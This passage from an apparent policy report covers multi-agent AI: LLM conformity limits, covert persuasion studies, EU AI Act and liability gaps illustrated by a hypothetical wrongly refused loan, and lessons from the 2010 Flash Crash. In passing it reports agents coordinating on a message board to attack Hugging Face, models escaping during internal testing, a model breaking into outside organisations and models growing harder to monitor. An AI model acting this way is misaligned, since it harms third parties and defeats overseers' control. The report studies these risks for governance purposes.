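For the whole group to agree in a reasonable time, the pull β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The required pull therefore rises with group size, while for most models the actual pull falls. The largest group that can readily agree is the one at which the two are equal. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. Their comparison figure for informal human groups is about 200.

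Among Llama 3 agents, a group of 150 split up, while one of its fragments, with 25 members, quickly agreed. A rule that targeted only large groups would have missed the smaller group, which could coordinate. How large a group can be and still coordinate also depends on the task. Ashery and colleagues' agents met in pairs and earned points for matching each other, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list of every opinion and earned nothing.

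These models are all old now, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply to current ones. De Marzo and colleagues found that the limit on group size grew exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test, which suggests that today's models could agree in much larger groups. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested still conformed, mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. Ten other participants often swayed a model no more than five did, and in many cases less. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also found no trend with group size. Conformity among its GPT-4o-mini agents stayed at 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40. The prompts told dissenting agents to fit in, so the level means little, but the lack of a trend is still informative. Neither result shows whether a small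 committed minority could still overturn a convention among current models.

In groups that include people, the proportion of agents may matter more than their number. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a group's descriptions of an ambiguous shape became over 40 rounds in random pairs. Compared with an all-human group, similarity was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower at a third and 14.5% lower at half. At three-quarters, it recovered to slightly above the all-human level, but now the people were adopting the agents' language, describing triangles and squares where a mostly human group had seen a rabbit.

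The groups were small, with only three agents in the one-eighth condition. Even so, replacing the model with a weaker one at the one-third mark eliminated the disruption. Any limit set as a proportion would therefore have to change with the model.

### The number of possible interactions

The number of possible pairs of agents rises with the number of agents, whatever the model. Each of n agents can interact with n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Three agents make 3 pairs and five make 10. The 1,200 agents on the message board in the July 2026 incident made 719,400 possible pairs, and twice as many agents would have made roughly four times as many pairs.

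This growth is a serious problem for anyone testing a system before release. At one test per second, checking every pair among 1,200 agents would take just over eight days, and checking every group of three would take about nine years. A tester could save time by treating identical copies as interchangeable, but only until their separate records of the task led them to behave differently.

The number of agents limits how many pairs can interact, but the channels between agents determine how many do. Ten thousand agents with no link between them have nearly 50 million possible pairs and no interactions. The agents on the message board sent about 70,000 messages, which could have connected fewer than a tenth of the possible pairs if each had gone to one recipient. Because the board was shared, however, a single post could reach all the other agents.

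### Reaching more people

The number of agents could also matter simply because more agents can reach more people. The Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on opinion, which is a reason to doubt that reach alone matters.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable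 from zero, and 21 percentage points.

Limited exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of those users never saw it do so. But people whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the topic had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

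This is evidence against the power of repeated, half-hidden messages, but the experiment tested one chatbot per person, not a group. A network of fake accounts can raise a topic unprompted and make one message appear to come from many people. Velez and colleagues' results cannot rule out an effect from that apparent agreement. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to observe.

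The strongest persuasive effects so far come from one agent talking openly to one person. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that single AI systems beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. They traced the advantage to how much information the AI could supply and how quickly. To hold such a conversation with a million voters, an operator would need a million separate runs of the agent, but the runs would not have to interact. The number of runs would then measure how many voters the campaign reached, while the persuasion would happen within each conversation.

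## What does present law require when several agents cause harm together?

Most AI laws give one company duties for one system. An example can show how they deal with harm that several agents cause together. A self-employed baker asks a bank for a €15,000 personal loan to repair the roof at home. Months earlier, a supplier delivered spoiled flour and agreed to put its €900 invoice on hold. The supplier's agent reports the invoice as unpaid, with a note about the dispute. A data broker's agent collects such reports from thousands of suppliers and lists every invoice that stays unpaid for 60 days as overdue. This is nearly always right, but the agent's format has no room for notes, so the listing omits the dispute. The bank's agent finds an overdue debt and refuses the loan, as the bank's lending policy requires.

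The refusal is wrong because the baker had no overdue debt. Yet each agent worked as its owner designed it to and would pass if tested alone. This is miscoordination, much like that of the two driving models that had learned different traffic rules, but here three companies own the agents and none of them can see the whole chain.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including judging whether a natural person is creditworthy, which the bank's agent does. The broker's agent would also qualify if it turned its records into a credit score, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count a scoring system as high-risk even when another company uses the score. The supplier's agent only handles invoices, so it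 is not high-risk.

Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the bank's agent assessed only companies, it would not be high-risk. The draft also excludes an agent that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. An agent that mainly looks for fraud is not high-risk either, even if the bank later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. An agent can therefore contribute to a refusal without anyone owing high-risk duties for it.

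The duties have not started. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Under the Act, a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the matching duties, so the remaining standards could settle how much testing of interactions the Act requires in practice.

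The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a group of AI systems as a single system when they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This stops a bank from splitting its lending agent into separate modules for gathering documents, calculating ratios and drafting the decision, and then claiming that each does only minor preparatory work. The draft expressly extends the principle to agents that interact through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

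Much depends on the word "intended", because under the Act a system's purpose is the one its provider gives it in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Nobody designed the chain that refused the baker's loan, and the supplier's agent has no lending purpose. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila AI institute in Quebec, Nugteren welcomes the single-system rule as a barrier to evasion but concludes that it misses risks that arise between agents under separate control.

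This seems right for the supplier, but less clearly so for the broker. If the bank buys the broker's data specifically to assess borrowers, a regulator could argue that their joint outputs decide the application. But then someone would have to be the provider of the combined system, and no company put that combination on the market. The Act does make a company a provider when it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job, as the European Commission reminds deployers in the general part of the draft. A bank that used an ordinary office agent to judge loans would therefore take on a provider's duties, but only for its own agent.

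According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter on the Act, the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even those will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some researchers would widen the high-risk category instead. Nugteren describes a proposal by Yousefi and colleagues for a "Risk Jump", under which any system with enough autonomy would count as high-risk, whatever its use. The Commission can already add uses to Annex III, so part of this may not need a new law. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent can start tasks unprompted and which tools it can reach, since an agent with access to bank accounts is more dangerous than one that searches the web. Both tests would probably miss the supplier's agent, which does one narrow job with little autonomy. Like the present categories, they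 measure the risk of one agent at a time.

### Duties to look for bad interactions

If the bank bought its agent from a software vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 9 will require the vendor to identify and reduce the reasonably foreseeable risks of its system. Nugteren points out that no vendor can test an agent against every system it might interact with, but also that as common protocols link more agents, vendors will find it harder to call these interactions unforeseeable.

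The vendor could find the fault in our example without access to the broker's agent. It could feed its own agent records that are disputed, duplicated or out of date, and check whether the agent refuses good borrowers. Nugteren recommends this kind of scenario testing, in which agents face conflicting instructions or systems that pursue other goals. Under that proposal, model providers would document what they know about interactions and disclose what they have not tested. Vendors and deployers would do most of the testing because they can see where the agent operates.

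Article 72(2), the Act's most direct provision on interaction, requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. But each provider can analyse only what it observes. The vendor may see a rise in refusals but can't see the note that the broker's agent dropped. The broker doesn't know what happened to the loan, and the supplier doesn't know that a loan existed. Nugteren finds no mechanism in the Act for providers to pool what they know.

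Article 73 covers serious incidents, including deaths, major property damage and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One wrong refusal probably wouldn't qualify, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated against an ethnic group could. A provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. In a chain of three agents, each company could honestly believe that another company's agent caused the incident, and none would report it.

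Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single event. They cite a 2025 cyberattack in which state-linked attackers gave Anthropic's model Claude a series of innocent-looking tasks, none of which was clearly a reportable incident. The Commission could correct much of this without changing the law, because the Act's definition of a serious incident also covers incidents that a system causes indirectly and doesn't require a malfunction.

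Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a way for outsiders to report incidents. Our example supports them, because the baker knows that the bank refused the loan and that the invoice was on hold, while no company in the chain knows both.

The bank will have its own duty to assess the agent's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and to notify the authorities of the result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The template would be a good place to ask where the agent gets its data and how people can correct it.

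### Duties on the companies behind the models

The three agents might all run on a model from the same company. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any "systemic risk" they pose, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers should evaluate, and it calls for techniques that make "ecosystems" of agents safe.

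Nugteren objects that testing a model's tendencies cannot reveal problems that exist only when models interact. This is true if the provider tests the model alone, but it could also run several copies together or pair its model with a competitor's. The experiment with the driving models did something similar. No such test would have found the fault in the baker's case, because none of the three agents had a tendency to collude or deceive. The trouble came from a 60-day rule and a missing field in the broker's software.

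Commitment 8 of the Code covers who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles within a single provider: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance. These roles would help in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where one company ran every agent, but they wouldn't help a bank, a broker and a supplier divide responsibility among themselves.

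Reports of failures also go to different regulators. Model providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If a model's behavior and a bank's settings jointly caused harm, each regulator would receive a report on only one of the two causes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

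The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that would use these powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

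The Commission used them for the first time in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told journalists that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

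*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic over a model that had broken into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

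Nearly four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still collecting information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it. The published questions concern how each company contains and monitors its own models. They are useful for investigating an attack by one company's agents, but would reveal little about how agents from different companies interact on the open web.

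It isn't clear that the Act covers the July attack, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Zhang Ying (2026), a commentator for *Internet Law Review*, calls this a structural gap, since the models that escaped were in internal testing. Constantin reports that lawyers also think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

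A reporting duty that depends on whether a model has been released works badly for a group in which some agents run on released models and others don't. If the Act covered only one of the two models behind the July attack, OpenAI would have to report only part of the attack.

The Act also does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later-discovered incident known as "RubyGems".

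### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, individual states have passed the main laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers of these models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Zhang Ying notes that SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer spends on retraining a model, and that an Illinois measure applies to the development of models as well as their release. These laws come closer than the AI Act to covering an incident during testing.

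SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Materially contribute" leaves room for other causes, such as another company's agents, but "single incident" could exclude harm that builds up over thousands of small interactions. The baker's loan is far below the threshold in any case.

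Singapore has addressed agents most directly. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) states that interactions between agents can create risks at the level of the whole system, and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. But the framework is voluntary, so the baker could not rely on it in court.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly regulate the content of services offered to the public. They exempt companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, which would probably include a bank that uses a lending agent internally. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms come closer to regulating coordinated activity. They forbid services from using algorithms to register fake accounts or to fake likes, comments and reposts, whatever the posts contain.

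| Rule | Who has the duties | What it requires on interaction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider and deployer of each system | Each provider analyses the interactions it can observe |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The provider of the model | The voluntary Code includes tests for collusion and miscoordination |
| California SB 53 | The developer of the model | Nothing specific, but a model need only contribute to a catastrophe |
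| Singapore's agentic framework | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Advice on errors that spread between agents |
| China's 2022 algorithm rules | The online service | A ban on fake accounts and fake engagement |

### Is existing law enough?

There is a good case that the baker doesn't need an AI law. The bank made the decision, and using software doesn't remove its obligations. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, companies must keep personal data accurate and correct it on request. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The court reached this result even though two companies had divided the work, which is hard to do under the Commission's draft guidelines. If several companies are responsible for harm from the same data processing, the GDPR also lets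 the victim claim the full amount from any one of them.

American law fits the example even better. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as amended, gives separate duties to lenders, credit reporting agencies and the businesses that supply those agencies with information, which correspond to the bank, the broker and the supplier. A lender that refuses someone because of a report must name the agency that provided it. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate and must investigate disputes, and the business that supplied the information must then investigate as well. Congress could write these rules without knowing about AI agents because it understood how information moves through the credit industry.

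This approach works because someone knows they have lost a loan, and the harm passed through a record about that person. Neither is true in many of the cases in earlier sections. When ten firms' agents overfish a lake, no agent makes a decision about anybody. When household agents all leave an energy retailer at once, each customer has only chosen a cheaper tariff. Nugteren accepts that competition law or rules for particular industries will suit some multi-agent risks better than the AI Act. But lawmakers write industry rules only after they understand how the industry's parts interact, and agents can create new combinations faster than a legislature can study them.

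Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make the most thorough case that the AI Act is ill-suited to agents. They argue that the Act relies on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role. All three are doubtful in the baker's case. The bank's agent depends on data from agents outside the bank, its error rate changes whenever the broker changes a rule, and the supplier doesn't know it has a role in lending.

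Their opening example shows why the second assumption matters. Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. Results there improved a great deal once the system had better models and tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An assessment in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted this. The second agent didn't prevent it either, so a regulator shouldn't accept a supervising agent as proof that a system is under control.

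Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a "many hands" problem, in which the Act relies on companies to disclose information to one another even though agents widen the gaps in what each company knows. They doubt that occasional checks by regulators can keep up with systems that act continuously.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act, which is supposed to prevent harm, while the strongest examples of existing law correct or compensate for harm after it happens. The GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act could get the baker's record corrected. They would do less to make anyone look for the thousand other borrowers whose disputed invoices went through the same broker, unless those borrowers complained too.

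### Proving which agent caused the harm

To win compensation, a victim usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The baker can easily show this, because he would have got the loan if the supplier had reported the invoice differently, the broker had kept the note or the bank had checked before refusing. All three companies therefore caused the refusal, and the court would have to decide whether any of them had been careless. The broker seems the most likely to be found careless, because a format with no room for disputes is a questionable design.

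The same test can fail completely in larger groups. When 100 agents crash the service with room for 60, removing any one of them would not have prevented the crash. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, many courts still hold each person who set a fire liable. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she couldn't tell which of them had made it, and divided liability by market share. A court could similarly divide the cost of a crash by how many agents each operator ran. But it would first have to find that the operators did something wrong, and sending an agent to a public service isn't normally wrong.

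Victims also need evidence of which agent was responsible. Nugteren cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI models the logs of failed multi-agent tasks. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the responsible step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs, and they marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. In English and American courts, a civil claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and evidence from a tool that is right 53.5% of the time would barely meet that standard.

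Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so today's tools may well do better, but two difficulties would remain. First, the experiment assumed that one agent was responsible, whereas correcting any one of three agents would have saved the baker's loan. Second, the researchers had the complete logs. In the baker's case, three companies would each hold a third of the logs, and each would be reluctant to give its share to a claimant. Even an operator with every log can be slow to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI was in July.

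The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, would ease some of these problems. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

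This directive deals more clearly with harm from interaction than the other rules described here. For example, a heating agent and an energy-buying agent from different makers might each wait for the other to turn the heat on until the pipes freeze and burst. If both products are defective, the homeowner can claim the whole repair bill from either maker, and the two makers then settle how to divide the cost.

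It does not help the baker, however, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. It also makes manufacturers liable, and the bank only uses the agent. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue companies that use AI carelessly, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Such claims now depend on each country's own law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and point to the fault of others. In a case with one agent, the law leaves the operator few ways to avoid liability. In a case with three, the bank can no longer argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that the broker's agent was to blame.

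Insurance could in theory pay victims while companies argue about fault. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley were looking to exclude AI liabilities that stem from systemic risks. Such risks are hard to insure because many policyholders can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million, and the total will usually fall within $20 million of that. If all the firms use the same agent and fail together, the average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. A group of similar agents can therefore be uninsurable even when each agent would be insurable on its own.

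### Could the group itself be liable?

If no single company is clearly to blame, the law might treat the group of agents as the wrongdoer, as it does with a company. Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, discusses this idea in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. He holds that a group is an agent in its own right only if it has some representation of its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A firm can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square cannot, even though it may move in patterns that nobody in it chose.

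List is concerned with "responsibility gaps", where a harm can't be traced to any particular person. Corporate liability already fills some of these gaps, because a court can order a company to pay even when no employee is individually at fault. List offers this as a template for AI but doesn't claim it would carry over directly. An open question for List is how to punish a group of AI agents, since a court can take a company's assets but the group may have none.

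When we apply the three conditions for group agency to real cases, they work best where there is already an operator to sue and fail where responsibility is hardest to assign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come fairly close to meeting them. They kept a shared message board, most of them pursued the same objective, and they could act on outside systems. But OpenAI ran all of them, so a court wouldn't need a theory of group agency to know whom to hold responsible. The agents that refused the baker's loan had no common goal, which makes them more like the crowd in the square.

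Legal status might be useful for a lasting group of agents that owns money and has no traceable operator. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI. A state could require such a company to hold capital and buy insurance before it starts trading, so that victims would have something to claim. But agents can form a group within minutes without registering anywhere, and a group that planned to cause harm would have no reason to register. Legal status could also shield operators from liability. If a group of agents could owe its own debts, an operator might give it a risky job and very little money, then abandon it when it failed.

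Holding operators liable avoids this, because they have assets to lose and can change what their agents do. But it would also make some operators liable for harm they could not have foreseen. If suppliers were liable for every use a distant bank made of their invoices, many would stop sharing payment records, including the accurate ones that help people get loans. A rule could limit this by making operators liable only for links they chose to create or could have inspected. In the baker's case, the bank and the broker would be liable because they dealt with each other under contract. The supplier might be liable for its arrangement with the broker, but not for the loan.

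An ordinary partnership may be a better model for some groups than a company. In many countries, people who run a business together for profit become partners without registering anything, and each is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Operators who deliberately pool their agents in a joint venture already look much like partners, and a court could treat them that way without giving the agents any legal status. It could not treat the bank, the broker and the supplier as partners, because they never went into business together.

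## What have rules for trading algorithms achieved?

Liability rules decide who pays after a failure, but financial regulators have also tried to prevent failures among interacting trading programs, mostly with rules on how fast a program acts and how it behaves. These programs are usually far simpler than AI agents, but they belong to rival firms, react to one another within milliseconds and can together cause a crash that none of their owners wanted. The regulators' experience is probably the best evidence we have of how rules for interacting programs work in practice.

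### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The temporary loss was nearly $1 trillion, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). The US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

The trouble began at 2:32 pm in New York, when prices were already unusually volatile. A mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that meant selling.

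High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began reselling the contracts, mostly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The fund's program treated this volume as demand. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 60,000, the program would sell 5,400, even though no more investors wanted to buy.

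By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in half a second. The last six points of the drop took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

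At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the software does this when a chain of stop orders would move the price by more than a set amount, six points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

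Many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not apply to them. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trading in a share, but orders could go to other exchanges. In an example given by CME Group, New York slowed trading in shares of the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, and less than two minutes later a share sold on another exchange for one cent. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

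### What researchers still dispute

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. Testing the fast programs on the previous days' trading would have given no reason to expect a crash.

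In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement, who called Sarao "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the flash crash. But *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), which examined orders that never traded as well as those that did, found it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. It found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing later in 2016, but his plea did not establish that the spoofing caused the crash.

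Accounts of the fund's program also differ. The data company Nanex argued that it never placed orders that would execute at once. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available. A third paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that the links between markets broke down. Traders normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which spreads the pressure of a large sale across markets. Without these traders, the fund could sell only to buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

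### The rules and the failures they answer

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the main duties of trading firms in detail, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) does the same for exchanges.

| Rule | What it requires | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order goes out | The firm's system blocks orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and limits how many messages it sends | Typing errors and runaway programs |
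| Cancel-all function | The firm can withdraw all its waiting orders from every exchange at once | A faulty program that staff cannot repair in time |
| Limits on orders relative to trades | The exchange monitors how many orders each member places for every trade | Floods of orders that overload systems or mislead others |
| Trading pauses | The exchange halts or restricts trading after a sharp price move | Sales that trigger more sales |
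| Testing | The firm tests a program away from the live market, then introduces it within set limits | Faults that appear only in use |

A failure at the American broker Knight Capital showed why these duties matter. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers. When the software went live on 1 August, old code on the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' requests had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which spread the problem to them.

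Under the EU rules, a firm's system must switch off a strategy after it has run a set number of times and keep it off until a member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to identify the program and the trader or client behind each order. Otherwise, it could only cancel all its orders at once. But firms do not always follow such rules. Since July 2011, the United States has required brokers to check orders before sending them, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million for failing to do so properly.

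The testing duties have a more basic gap, because no firm has its rivals' programs to test against. EU firms must check that their systems can handle twice their highest recent message traffic and communicate properly with the exchange. They must also check that a program will not contribute to disorder when markets are under stress, but they have to guess how their rivals' programs would react.

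For order limits, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) requires exchanges to calculate a ratio by dividing a member's orders by its trades and subtracting one. A firm that places 10,000 orders and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 199. Exchanges also calculate the ratio by volume, so a large order counts for more than a small one.

The crash led most directly to changes in trading pauses. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first American response, a trial that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. It applies on every US exchange, so orders can no longer be sent to another exchange when one pauses trading, as happened with Accenture.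 In the EU, exchanges set their own thresholds. Markets Media reported in 2025 that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, had sent the European Commission draft rules to make the exchanges' practices more consistent.

### Two messages a second

The EU also has a numerical test for high-frequency trading. A firm meets it if it uses equipment designed to minimise delay, its system decides on orders without human intervention, and it sends messages at a high rate. Article 19 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) defines a high rate as an average of at least two messages a second in any one financial instrument, or at least four across all instruments on a trading venue. The article was still in the EU regulation in 2026, but the UK finished revoking its own copy in October 2025.

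A firm that meets the test can still trade fast, but it must get a licence, even if it trades only its own money, and keep a record of every order, including those it cancels. The threshold of two messages a second comes to 61,200 messages over a trading day of eight and a half hours, so no human trader will reach it by accident.

An average can still miss a dangerous burst. A firm that sends 30,000 messages in one minute and none for the rest of the day averages just under one a second. The limits also apply to each trading venue separately, so a firm could send each of five venues 3.9 messages a second, spread over several instruments, and stay below both limits. These gaps may be acceptable in a licensing rule, because firms that trade this fast usually do so all day, but the limits would be a poor way to detect a crash as it begins.

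### Do pauses and order limits work?

The CME's five-second pause is the best-known success. Its timing is consistent with it having helped end the fall, although nobody can know what the price would have done without it. Broader evidence on pauses is mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq order data to study the pauses that US regulators introduced after 2010. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a sensible price, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Traders also changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

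A pause can even encourage the selling it is meant to stop. Suppose a share trades at $91 and trading will halt at $90. An owner who may need cash today has a reason to sell before the halt, and that sale pushes the price closer to $90. Researchers call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a pause can lower prices and make them more volatile as they near the threshold.

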